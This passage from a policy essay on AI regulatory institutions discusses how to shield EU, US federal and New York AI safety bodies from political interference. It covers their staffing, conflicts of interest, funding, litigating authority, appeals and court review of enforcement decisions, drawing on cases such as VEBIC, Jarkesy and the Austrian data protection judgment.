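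The EU judges answered that a legislature decides an independent authority's purpose and powers. It can also choose the authority's leaders and require regular reports, and courts can overturn unlawful decisions. On this view, independence is itself a democratic choice, which a later legislature can reverse. In the United States, Sotomayor's dissent similarly argued that Congress created commissions because it wanted decisions based on nonpartisan expertise.

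That answer is sound but incomplete, because legislatures are often slow to correct a regulator that has become too cautious or too friendly with the industry. A government needs some way to change an AI regulator's general direction after an election, especially because AI changes so fast. The accountability objection is much weaker for individual cases, because it assumes that voters can see what the government did. If an aide persuaded DIGIT to drop one report in March 2027, voters in New York's next election for governor would not know. American voters could not have held anyone responsible for silencing CAISSI if officials had not leaked the instruction.

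The elected government should be able to set the regulator's general priorities, in public and in writing, but not to tell it how to decide a particular case. Where a constitution lets the president dismiss the regulator at will, the law should still require publication of any instruction about a case, so that voters know who is responsible. National security needs a narrow exception. If officials want a case paused to protect an intelligence operation, they could send the written request to a legislative committee with security clearance instead of publishing it, and the pause could lapse after 30 days unless they renewed it.

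## Control over staff, pay and budget

If the head of DIGIT refuses to drop the late report, the governor's aide can try to influence the analyst who reads it and drafts the memo on whether to refer it to the attorney general. If the superintendent of financial services decides that analyst's next promotion, a hint that the superintendent finds the AI office difficult may be enough to change the memo. Job security for the head would not prevent this, because the head would see only a well-argued recommendation to close the file.

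### The Austrian data protection case

The fullest legal treatment of this problem is *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about the body that enforced data protection law in Austria. Its six members had five-year terms, and a statute freed them from all instructions. Austria argued that this gave them the "complete independence" that EU law required. The judges agreed that freedom from instructions was essential but held that it wasn't enough, because a government can also influence decisions indirectly.

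The judges objected first to the position of the managing member, who ran the commission's daily business while the others served part-time. The commission's internal rules required this member to be a federal civil servant, and in practice the post had always gone to an official of the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. Austrian civil service law let superiors guide their officials, correct their faults and encourage their promotion. A superior in the Chancellery could not tell the managing member how to decide a case, but could still assess the member's performance. The judges thought that hope of promotion could lead to "prior compliance", the danger they had identified in the German case two years earlier. The commission also supervised the Chancellery's use of personal data, so it could hardly seem impartial with a Chancellery official in charge.

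Austria replied that the commission had written its own internal rules and could choose a different managing member at any time. The judges rejected this argument and held that the state had to guarantee independence by law.

The commission's office had the same weakness, because the Chancellery supplied its staff, who remained Chancellery officials. Austria said the staff merely carried out the members' decisions. The judges answered that part-time members with a heavy workload relied largely on their staff. This is surely right, because whoever summarises a file has considerable influence over what happens to it.

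Finally, the Chancellor had an unconditional right to information about all aspects of the commission's work at any time. Austria argued that this right linked the commission to parliament and gave the Chancellor no way to influence cases. But the Chancellor could have asked about an open case against the Chancellery, and the staff would have known from the question alone that he was watching.

The judges didn't ask whether anyone had improperly influenced a decision. They also held that an independent authority doesn't need a separate budget. Its funding may come under a ministry's budget heading, provided that the way it gets staff and equipment leaves it free to make its own decisions.

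The European Commission first complained to Austria in July 2005, more than seven years before the judgment. A legislature should therefore settle staffing in the original statute rather than rely on a court to correct it later. Like the German ruling, the case applied the stricter data protection standard, so it is a guide for designing AI bodies but does not bind them. DIGIT, the AI Office and CAISSI would probably all fail that standard, because the staff of each belong to a larger department whose managers control their careers.

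### Rules to draft from the judgment

Five rules would deal with what the judges found:

1. The body chooses, assesses, promotes and disciplines its own staff, and nobody works for it while holding another government post.
2. When a ministry lends an official, the body writes the official's appraisal, and the ministry may not recall the official early.
3. Ministers may ask for accounts, statistics and general reports, but not for information about an open case.
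4. A ministry may run the payroll and the building, but may not cut posts or move money during the year.
5. These protections appear in the statute, since a nervous head can rewrite internal rules.

The EU has since put the first rule into the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires data protection authorities to choose their own staff and puts those staff under the exclusive direction of the authorities' members. The regulation also goes further than the judges did on money by requiring each authority to have a separate, public annual budget.

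Staff on loan from other departments will cause the most trouble, because a new body usually has to borrow people. A lawyer who expects to return to the industry ministry next year has a reason to keep that ministry happy, whoever writes the lawyer's appraisal. The body should keep such people off cases in which their home department has an interest. Shared computer systems are a less obvious risk. A department that administers the body's email can read it, so the body itself needs to control who can open case files.

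Former officials say that CAISSI's staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. This resembles the Austrian Chancellor's right to information, except that no statute provides for it. A ban on formal requests alone would not cover this reporting, so the third rule should include informal briefings too.

### Supervising the body's own people

When staff no longer answer to a ministry, someone else has to check for laziness, leaks and favours to industry. The body's own managers can do most of this if the rules are clear.

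In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that an inspector at the Minerals Management Service, the American offshore drilling regulator, had examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with that company. To avoid such conflicts of interest, an AI body should require staff to declare job talks with a company on the day they begin and to hand over any file involving it.

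Staff shouldn't hold shares in any frontier developer, including those not under investigation, because an order that takes one developer's model off the market may raise the value of its rivals. Broad index funds are harmless enough to allow. Recruits from unlisted companies may own shares that they can't easily sell. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays an analyst's remark that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing stock market listings, which would eventually make their shares easier to sell. In the meantime, the body could give recruits a year to sell and keep them off cases that could affect the share price. American federal officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict can defer the capital gains tax, and other governments could copy this at little cost.

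A cooling-off period bars former officials from working for certain companies for a time after they leave. In 2002 the federal examiner in charge of supervising Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank. A Senate inquiry later found that he had advised against formal action over its weak controls on money laundering. In 2004 Congress imposed a one-year cooling-off period during which senior examiners may not take pay from a bank they recently supervised.

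Staff can also grow too close to a company without wanting a job there. An engineer who supervises the same developer for six years comes to depend on its staff for quick answers, and may start to excuse their mistakes. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step down after five years. AI supervisors could rotate after three years, with a few months' overlap so that successors can learn the company's systems. Rotation has a serious drawback in a small office, where perhaps two people understand a given developer's monitoring.

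Access logs for sensitive files record who opened each file and when. They help trace leaks and protect uninvolved staff. Someone outside the case team needs to read the logs regularly, or nobody will notice if an official keeps opening files on a company assigned to another team.

An inspector outside the chain of command should have access to these logs, the declarations of interest and the staff. The head of the body should not be able to dismiss the inspector or edit the findings. The president's dismissal of federal inspectors general in 2025 suggests that it would be safer to give the job to the legislature's auditor than to the executive. A body of 40 people doesn't need a full-time inspector, and a few weeks of an auditor's time each year would probably be enough.

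Outside checks on an enforcement body's staff matter more when the public can't check them itself. According to a Politico report relayed by the Croatian news site tportal, the Commission does not name most of the experts who will investigate developers, citing its usual practice for junior officials. Anonymity shields these experts from lobbying, but it also stops outsiders from noticing when an investigator used to work for the company under investigation.

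### Strict rules and a small pool of experts

Very strict hiring rules could leave the body with nobody who understands the models. Known past and present staff of the AI Office's safety unit include Simon Möller, who came from Google, and Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor and has since left the Commission. CAISSI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led alignment work at OpenAI. A ban on hiring from developers would have excluded people like these.

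According to tportal, the unit's head, Matthieu Delescluse, is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience who worked on telecoms policy and roaming charges and has no direct experience of AI safety. He has no obvious ties to developers, but he has to rely on his staff's technical judgement. This may work well if the staff are strong, and his reliance on them is another reason to protect them from outside pressure.

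Long cooling-off periods deter recruits more than any other rule. Suppose an engineer leaving the body could earn $1 million a year at a developer and $200,000 elsewhere. A two-year ban on working for any developer would cost the engineer $1.6 million, which is more than 13 years' pay at $120,000, roughly the top salary in recent AI Office advertisements. A six-month ban limited to companies whose files the engineer handled would cost at most $400,000, and nothing if a developer outside the ban offered the same pay. The body could also keep paying the engineer's salary during those six months, at a cost of $60,000.

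The evidence on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes regulators more lenient is mixed. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) found in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively. Law firms may want lawyers with a reputation for toughness, but an AI developer hiring an engineer may prefer someone who was easy to work with, so the finding is only limited reassurance.

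It is probably best to be strict about how staff behave in the job and more relaxed about where they worked before. Staff would own no shares in any developer, would declare job talks immediately, and would not work on their former employer's cases for a year. After leaving, most would face only the six-month limit, while the head and the leaders of major cases would wait a year or more. Nobody could ever represent a developer in a case they had worked on for the state.

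### How many people the existing bodies have

In May 2024 the Commission planned to employ more than 140 people in the AI Office, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that about 16 months later the office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of 2025. In summer 2026 a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS. That met the original target but fell short of the roughly 160 staff the later plan implied.

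Most of the AI Office's staff work outside its safety unit, which oversees the most powerful models, on tasks such as promoting research. Counts of the unit's staff are fairly close. At the end of July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 and tportal gave 37, while the researcher Théophile Touzet estimated 35. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying over 40. The differences may come from people joining and leaving, or from whether the count includes temporary staff.

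AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was expanding by "an additional 38 people". If all 38 had joined the existing unit, it would have grown to about 75. But according to Uuk, the New York Times still counted only about 40 in late September. The 38 were therefore probably either the existing team, described as additional, or posts that the Commission had yet to fill.

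Estimates of how many people the EU needs range from more than 150 to at least 200, partly because they cover different work. Touzet thinks supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people, about four times as many as the present unit has. A report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 by 2030 for all general-purpose models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 for the safety and compliance units together.

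#### Why hiring is slow

The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and the head of the Office filled in. Applications for a lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but Transformer found the post still empty about nine months later. Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

The European Commission's AI Office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with low tax, whereas technical staff at leading developers can earn more than $1 million a year. The Commission also requires EU citizenship and faces political pressure to balance nationalities, so it has fewer candidates to choose from. The UK AI Security Institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles and can pay more than the usual civil service rates. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about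 90 were technical. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute that year.

Raising the pay of 30 specialists from $120,000 to $300,000 would cost $5.4 million a year, which is small compared with the revenue of the companies they supervise. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain told Politico that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay. Secure contracts also help independence, because a specialist on a short contract has to please whoever decides whether to renew it.

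#### The scientific panel

The Commission can also draw on outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a scientific panel of 60 members with two-year terms. The panel advises on evaluation methods, systemic risks and which models count as the most powerful, and the AI Office can appoint some of its members to evaluate a model.

The panel's sixty experts have other jobs, so comparing their number with the safety unit's staff overstates how much work they can do. If each gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 person-days, equal to three full-time staff. Its main value is probably specialist knowledge that the office needs only occasionally. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers and to publish declarations of interest, so the public can learn more about their interests than about those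 of most investigators.

#### American and British budgets

CAISI has less money than either European body. Transformer reported that Congress gave it $10 million for the year, and that it also had a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Together these provide about $15 million in 2026. The UK institute has nearly $90 million, which is almost six times as much, or about nine times as much if the loan is excluded.

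The British institute began with £100 million and the EU's AI Office with €46.5 million. These figures are only loosely comparable, because neither is an annual budget and the AI Office spends part of its money on promotion and research.

### How many people the work takes

Suppose 12 developers each release four models a year, and six people spend 20 working days reviewing each release. The reviews would take 12 × 4 × 6 × 20, or 5,760, person-days a year. At 200 working days per person, the body would need about 29 full-time staff for reviews alone, not counting investigations. No existing law requires a full review of every release, so this estimate is for an ambitious regulator.

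| Assumptions (12 developers throughout) | Person-days a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Four releases each; six people for 20 days | 5,760 | 29 |
| Two releases each; six people for 20 days | 2,880 | 14 |
| Twelve releases each; six people for 20 days | 17,280 | 86 |
| Four releases each; ten people for 30 days | 14,400 | 72 |
| One full review each; two people for five days on each of three other releases | 1,800 | 9 |

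A regulator's workload depends as much on the number of releases as on the depth of review, and developers control the number of releases. A company that replaces its model every month could overwhelm a regulator without meaning to. The obvious defence, shown in the last row of the table, is to review one major release thoroughly and check the rest for important changes. This risks missing a dangerous change in a release that looked minor.

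Investigations require additional staff. If one occupies eight people for 100 days, it uses the equivalent of four full-time staff, so three a year would use 12. Together with the 29 reviewers this makes 41, already more than the safety unit's 36, without counting staff to write guidance or manage the office. Touzet's figure of 150 is plausible for a regulator that expects frequent releases and serious disputes, since six releases a year, the deeper review and ten investigations would need 148 people. It looks high against most rows of the table.

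Slow hiring raises the number of posts a body needs. If specialists stay for two and a half years and each replacement takes nine months, each post is empty for nine months in every 39. The body then needs about 38 posts to keep 29 people at work. If hiring took three months, 32 would be enough. Security clearances for work on secret findings would lengthen the wait, so a body should start the clearance process before it needs the staff.

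### Where the money comes from

Most public bodies depend on an annual appropriation, the sum a legislature votes them each year. This keeps them answerable to elected politicians, but it also lets those politicians weaken enforcement without openly changing the law. Legislators who support a body may also be unable to secure its funding. According to Transformer, some members of Congress recently wanted to authorise closer to $100 million for CAISSI, but a procedural rule held their bill to a $20 million ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Even an authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later. A legislature that gives a body large duties should therefore check that those who control the money have agreed to fund them.

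Charging developers fees avoids an annual vote on the regulator's budget, but it can make the regulator dependent on the companies' money. The RAISE Act makes New York's Department of Financial Services responsible for assessing fees, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress has since abolished, was funded by fees from the savings banks it regulated, and Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15 per cent of its revenue. The office knew of serious problems in the bank's mortgage lending for years but did little to stop them, and the bank failed in 2008. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their type of licence, which gave the office another reason to be lenient.

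With 12 developers paying equally, each would supply about 8 per cent of an AI body's budget. A fee for each release would create a worse incentive, because the body would lose income by blocking or delaying releases. If it cost $15 million a year and charged $312,500 for each of 48 releases, blocking 12 of them or delaying them past the end of the year would cut its income by a quarter. A fixed total works better. The legislature sets the $15 million, and each developer pays a share based on its revenue, whether or not it releases anything. If one developer leaves the market, the others cover its share.

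Companies that fund their regulator may also expect something in return. American drug makers began paying fees to the Food and Drug Administration in 1992, and in exchange the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed the data. Patients did get new drugs sooner, and the fees paid for many more reviewers. For AI, the legislature should set any deadlines itself, without bargaining over them when it renews the fees.

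Fines are the worst of these sources. A body funded by fines has a reason to pursue easy cases against rich companies, and it loses income when everyone obeys the law. The US Justice Department found in 2015 that the city of Ferguson, Missouri, had let its need for revenue from fines shape its policing. Income from fines is also unpredictable. At New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation, it would take 15 such penalties to fund the $15 million body for a year, while a single maximum EU fine on a company with $20 billion in revenue would fund it for 40 years. Fines should go to the general treasury. Britain's financial regulator uses a reasonable compromise, keeping enough to cover its enforcement costs and passing the rest to the treasury.

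A levy on developers, with its total fixed for about five years, looks like the best main source of funding, because the body's budget would not depend on an annual vote or on any single developer. A determined legislature could still cut it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the central bank, outside the annual vote, but Congress cut its funding cap by almost half in 2025. The levy should also build up a reserve for large cases, because a developer that knows the body can afford only one major lawsuit a year has a strong incentive to prolong it.

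## Who may go to court and who may appeal

An enforcement body that has the money for a long lawsuit may still lack the legal right to take part in one. If a developer challenges the body's decision and only a minister's lawyers may defend it in court, a minister who dislikes the decision does not need to give an instruction or dismiss anyone. The lawyers can fail to appear, so the judges hear only from the developer.

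Litigating authority is the power to bring, defend and appeal court cases through one's own lawyers, without another office's consent. A statute can give the powers to sue, defend, appeal and settle to different offices, so it is easiest to assess them separately. The power to sue matters most where only a court can impose a penalty, as in the three American states, while the power to defend matters where the enforcement body imposes penalties itself. If the body cannot appeal, one mistaken judgment can weaken a rule for years. The power to settle can undo the other three, because whoever holds it can accept $50,000 for a breach just after a court has set the penalty at $1 million.

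### A fine that nobody defended

The leading European case is *VEBIC*, decided by the European Court of Justice in 2010, which concerned the price of bread. Belgium stopped regulating that price in July 2004, and the economy minister asked the national Competition Council to look for price-fixing. The council found that VEBIC, a federation of Flemish artisan bakers, had been sending its members an index of rising costs. Every baker started from the previously regulated price, so bakers who applied the index would all arrive at the same new price. In January 2008 the council fined the federation €29,121, and the federation appealed to a court in Brussels.

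The council could not take part in that appeal. The Belgian statute allowed the economy minister to appear but didn't mention the council, and many Belgian scholars read that omission as a prohibition (Petit, 2011, *The judgment of ECJ in VEBIC*). The statute also called the council an "administrative court", and a court cannot be a defendant before another court. The minister, who had asked for the investigation, filed nothing. The Brussels judges had only the bakers before them, and asked the European court whether EU law allowed this.

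No article of the EU's competition regulation expressly gave authorities a right to defend their decisions in court, so the EU's Court of Justice derived one from each country's duty to choose authorities in a way that makes the rules effective. The court reasoned that if the authority were absent, a reviewing court might be "captive" to the company's arguments, a serious risk in cases that involve complex legal and economic assessments. Without an authority in court, a judge who has to interpret a frontier developer's monitoring logs would depend at least as much on the developer.

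The judgment left authorities free to decide when appearing in court is worth the effort, but an authority that almost never appeared would undermine the rules. Countries may also choose which part of the authority goes to court, such as its investigators. Rizzuto writes in *The procedural implications of VEBIC* that the court had not ruled on this question before and that national practice varied widely.

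Eight years later, Article 30 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1* (2018) gave competition authorities more detailed rights. Where one body investigates and a court decides, the investigating body must be able to bring its case directly to that court. When a company challenges a decision or the enforcement of a fine, the authority must be able to take part "of its own right", as prosecutor, defendant or respondent. It can also appeal if it loses, or if a judge refuses prior authorisation for an inspection.

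The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2024) records that 22 of the 27 member states missed the 2021 deadline for putting the directive into national law. Competition authorities in every member state can now bring or defend their cases, but some still cannot appeal when a judge refuses an inspection. This gap matters because an authority that cannot get the evidence will not be able to reach a decision in the first place.

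#### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act has no equivalent of Article 30 for national authorities. Article 70 requires them to be independent and properly resourced, but gives them no right to go to court. Article 99 guarantees "effective judicial remedies" to companies facing a fine, but gives the authority no matching right to defend the fine. The General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, requires each country to let its data protection authority start or join legal proceedings.

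An AI authority whose government kept it out of court could still rely on the reasoning in *VEBIC*. Article 99 requires governments to ensure that penalties are effectively implemented, which is close to the wording the judges used in 2010. The argument looks fairly strong, but the bakers' case took almost three years from the fine to the judgment, and an AI authority might wait as long. National legislators can avoid the dispute by adding one sentence to the law that names the authority. In Germany the practical difference may be small, because the Federal Network Agency already defends its telecoms decisions in court.

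### Reviewing the Commission's fines

The Commission makes the decisions on frontier models, and its Legal Service defends them in court. A developer fined under Article 101 can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the decision. It has two months to do so, plus ten days that the court rules add for distance. Article 101 gives the EU courts "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine based on their own view of what the breach deserves. They can annul an order to restrict or withdraw a model, but they cannot rewrite it.

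Either side can appeal from the General Court to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. If the General Court found that the engineers in the late-report example did not understand their logs until 9 March, the Commission would normally have to accept that finding, unless the court had plainly distorted the evidence. The Commission could still argue that the court had misread the words "without undue delay". A body in this position has one real chance to prove its facts, so it needs its best technical witnesses at the first hearing.

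The AI Office controls none of these choices. The Legal Service reports to the Commission's president, and the Commission as a whole decides whether to appeal. The Commission has appealed some defeats in competition cases but not others. It fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, appealed when the General Court annulled most of the decision in 2022, and lost in October 2024. It did not appeal when the same court annulled a €997 million fine on Qualcomm, also in 2022. The Commission may have had good legal reasons for treating the cases differently, but outsiders cannot easily check because it does not have to publish its reasons for not appealing.

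### Who represents a federal agency

In the United States, the Justice Department handles the federal government's litigation unless Congress provides otherwise. The solicitor general, a senior department official appointed by the president, decides whether the government appeals a loss. An agency can recommend an appeal but normally cannot file one itself.

There is a good case for this arrangement. One office can stop two agencies from arguing opposite readings of the same statute, and it can drop a weak appeal that would create a bad precedent. The Supreme Court also accepts a far larger share of the solicitor general's petitions than of other parties'. A small AI office that handles one appeal every few years would struggle to match the solicitor general's experience. But the solicitor general has to weigh the AI office's case against the interests of every other department, including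 those that buy models from the defendant.

Congress has made exceptions, and the FTC has one of the broadest. It can use its own lawyers to seek injunctions and compensation for consumers and to defend many of its orders. When it wants a civil penalty, it must first offer the case to the Justice Department, which has 45 days to take it. If the FTC litigated a case itself and the solicitor general declines to take it to the Supreme Court, the FTC can do so on its own.

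The FTC used its independent litigating authority to appeal to the Supreme Court after a federal appeals court threw out its order against Schering-Plough in 2005. The FTC had objected to payments that the drug maker made to keep cheaper rivals off the market. The solicitor general advised the Court not to hear the appeal, and the Court declined it. In 2013, with the solicitor general now arguing the FTC's side, the Court held in *FTC v. Actavis* that such payments can break competition law. Independent authority had let the FTC press its view publicly while the Justice Department disagreed, but winning took eight years and a change in the department's position.

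Such authority offers much less protection when the president can replace the people who use it. In August 2024, a judge in Texas struck down an FTC rule that banned most agreements preventing workers from joining a competitor. The FTC appealed, but in September 2025, under new leadership, it voted to drop the appeal. A February 2025 executive order also bars federal employees, including those at independent agencies, from contradicting the president's or attorney general's legal positions in court without permission. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could fire a commissioner who defied the order.

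Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary for AI security would depend on the Justice Department for all four powers. The bill's role for state attorneys general would then be the best protection against federal inaction.

### Juries and the meaning of the statute

The constitutional right to a jury also limits when a federal body can impose its own fines. The SEC once used in-house judges to penalise fraud, and in one such case it fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that they were entitled to a jury. It reasoned that civil penalties are meant to punish, which was traditionally a job for courts of law, and that the charge closely resembled common-law fraud.

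The ruling does not clearly cover every fine. It left in place *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which let a workplace safety agency impose penalties without a jury for breaking duties that Congress had newly created. Missing a 72-hour reporting deadline looks more like breaking one of those duties than like fraud, but a charge that a developer lied about its model's safety looks very much like fraud. Congress would be unwise to build an AI body around that distinction, since a developer could spend years disputing which category a penalty belongs to.

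Suing for penalties in an ordinary federal court avoids the *Jarkesy* problem but takes longer. A jury would decide whether the developer broke the law, and the judge would set the penalty. In the late-report case, jurors with no technical background would have to decide when a few engineers had enough evidence for a reasonable belief. *Jarkesy* matters less for orders to correct or withdraw a model, because these orders are meant to prevent harm, not to punish. It also does not bind the states, whose own constitutions govern jury trials in their courts.

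In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year practice in which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Herring fishers had challenged a rule that could make them pay about $710 a day for government-approved observers on their boats. Federal judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find an agency's experience persuasive and still give weight to its findings of fact. If Congress expressly authorises an agency to define a term, judges check only that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly.

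The July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses both kinds of drafting. The under secretary must write criteria for when a change to a model counts as a "substantial modification", so courts would probably respect a careful rule on that subject. But the bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" only as a risk that is "present or impending", and gives no one the power to define it further. A judge would decide what "impending" means, perhaps in the middle of a dispute over an emergency halt. A legislature that wants engineers to settle such questions has to say so in the statute.

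### DIGIT and the attorney general

New York divides litigation between the attorney general and DIGIT, which answer to different people. Under the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. DIGIT's penalties cover only the disclosure statement and unpaid fees.

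The violations that DIGIT and the attorney general can pursue overlap. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) says the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to file a disclosure statement. DIGIT's own penalty for not filing applies "in addition to" any other penalty under the act. A developer that went 200 days without filing could therefore owe DIGIT $200,000 and still face a claim from the attorney general for up to $1 million. Nothing in the act makes a settlement with one office binding on the other.

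Neither office can use the act to penalise a smaller developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The attorney general might use general consumer protection law instead, as other states have done in cases about chatbots and AI agents, The Legal 500 reports.

The act has no procedure for settling a disagreement between the offices. If DIGIT wants a lawsuit over the late report and the attorney general doesn't, there is no lawsuit, and DIGIT cannot appeal the refusal. The governor cannot order the elected attorney general to sue under the act either.

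The opposite disagreement is harder to predict. The attorney general does not need a referral from DIGIT to sue, but she may not know that a report was late. The act gives her no right to see DIGIT's files, and freedom-of-information requests do not cover incident reports. She would have to learn of the incident from an employee or her own investigation.

DIGIT can also weaken a case before it starts. If it agrees to a different timetable for a developer's quarterly risk summaries, the attorney general could hardly sue over a summary that missed the usual date. It can accept a federal reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to New York's, and a developer that meets that standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting duty. Davis Polk notes that no such federal standard exists yet. If DIGIT approved one that the attorney general considered too weak, she would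 have to persuade a court that DIGIT had exceeded its powers.

That would be awkward, because the attorney general normally represents state agencies in court. If a developer challenged one of DIGIT's daily penalties, the attorney general's lawyers would usually defend it, even if they disagreed with it. DIGIT's position is a little like the Belgian council's, although an elected attorney general has less reason than an economy minister to protect a local company. DIGIT and the attorney general could resolve most of this with a written agreement. Under it, DIGIT would send over every incident report within a day, each office would consult the other before settling, and outside lawyers would defend DIGIT if the attorney general declined. A later officeholder could abandon the agreement, so the rule on sharing incident reports should be in the statute, as it already is in Illinois.

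### Suspending an order while the case continues

A developer ordered to withdraw a model may gain little from winning in three years, so it will want a judge to suspend the order at once. Under EU law, the Commission's decisions stay in force during a challenge unless the court suspends them. To obtain a suspension, the developer has to show that its case has some merit, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, and that its interests outweigh those on the other side. American judges apply a similar test but usually want a stronger showing that the developer will win. In German administrative law, by contrast, a challenge normally suspends an official's order unless a statute or the authority provides otherwise.

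A dispute about online advertising shows why the body needs a right to appeal at this stage too. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish a searchable record of the adverts they carry. In September 2023 the president of the General Court suspended that duty for Amazon, which said publication would reveal valuable secrets. The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice restored the duty. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious harm without a suspension, but gave more weight to the public risks the law addresses. Without the appeal, Amazon could have kept its record private until the main case ended.

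An AI safety order should stay in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, because no later judgment can repair the harm if the model causes a catastrophe in the meantime. The developer also needs a fast hearing, perhaps within two weeks, because a mistaken order could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. But requiring a company to pay a fine before the case is decided serves little purpose, since it can provide a bank guarantee and pay only if it loses.

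### Contesting a failure to act

Developers have good reason to challenge decisions against them, but hardly anyone can challenge a decision not to act against a developer. In the United States, courts cannot review most refusals to enforce under *Heckler v. Chaney*. The Supreme Court also held in *United States v. Texas* (2023) that two states could not sue over federal immigration enforcement priorities, because one party generally has no legal interest in whether the government enforces the law against another.

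Two narrower routes remain. A court can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires. The FRONTIER Act's duty to review every developer's incident report might qualify, if someone could show that the failure to review a report harmed them. Courts will also review an agency's refusal to make rules. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency had to give reasons based on the statute for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases. The ruling led to the finding that White House officials later refused to open, so winning in court did not guarantee prompt action.

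New York courts can likewise order an official to perform a duty that involves no discretion. A judge could order DIGIT to read the late report, which it "shall review", and perhaps to consider a referral, but not to make one. The person suing would also have to know the report existed, and few outsiders will.

EU law lets people sue the Commission for failing to act, after a formal request and a two-month wait. Private applicants must show that the missing decision would have been addressed to them or would have affected them directly and individually, which a citizen worried about a model can rarely do. Article 89 of the AI Act lets companies that build products on another company's model lodge a complaint. A developer's direct rival has no such right unless it also uses the model. The act sets no deadline for answering complaints.

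Data protection law has a better rule. A person who complains to an authority can go to court if the authority does not deal with the complaint or report progress within three months. In 2024 the Court of Justice held that the authority does not have to fine every offender, so the right to an answer does not let complainants insist on a punishment. A similar rule for AI could cover employees who report a breach, business customers and other public authorities. Rivals would probably sometimes misuse it, but a short written refusal takes the body far less work than an investigation.

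### Three ways to appeal one lost case

Suppose a court annuls a developer's $1 million penalty for reporting an incident late, holding that a company does not know of an incident until its senior managers agree on what happened. In the EU, the first court to hear the challenge could do this. In the American systems, a court would have imposed the penalty, so a higher court would annul it.

| | European Union | Federal US (FRONTIER Act, if passed) | New York |
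|---|---|---|---|
| Who obtained the penalty | The Commission, by its own decision | The US attorney general, in a trial court | The state attorney general, in a trial court |
| Who annulled it | General Court | Federal court of appeals | Appellate Division |
| Who decides whether to appeal | The Commission | The solicitor general | The state attorney general |
| What the technical office can do | The AI Office can recommend an appeal | The under secretary can recommend an appeal | DIGIT has no formal role |
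| Time limit | Two months and ten days | 90 days | 30 days |
| Whether the highest court must hear the case | Yes, on points of law | No | Usually not, unless two judges dissented on the law |

Suppose an appeal would cost $400,000 in lawyers' time and, with a 30 per cent chance of success, recover $300,000 on average. An official who counted only the money would let the judgment stand. But the judgment also lets every developer delay the start of its 72 hours by keeping its managers in disagreement. The technical office will see that damage most clearly, yet it does not decide whether to appeal in any of the three systems.

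The solicitor general might well decline, since the Supreme Court takes very few cases and this one would look minor beside the government's other business. New York's attorney general has more reason to appeal, because her own unit brought the case and would have to work under the ruling. DIGIT could also write a rule stating whose knowledge starts the time limit, although a court could strike it down if it conflicted with the act. The Commission could issue guidance on "undue delay", but that guidance would not bind the EU courts.

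A new statute should let the enforcement body defend and appeal cases through its own lawyers, after giving the government's central lawyers notice and a chance to file their own arguments. If the government insists on central control, a version of the FTC's 45-day rule would work. The central lawyers would have to take the case by a fixed date, early enough to leave time for an appeal, or the body could proceed alone. If they refused, they would publish their reasons only after the case ended, so that the other side could not use them. The central lawyers should also need the body's written consent to settle for less than a court has already awarded.

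## Protecting company secrets without hiding the regulator's work

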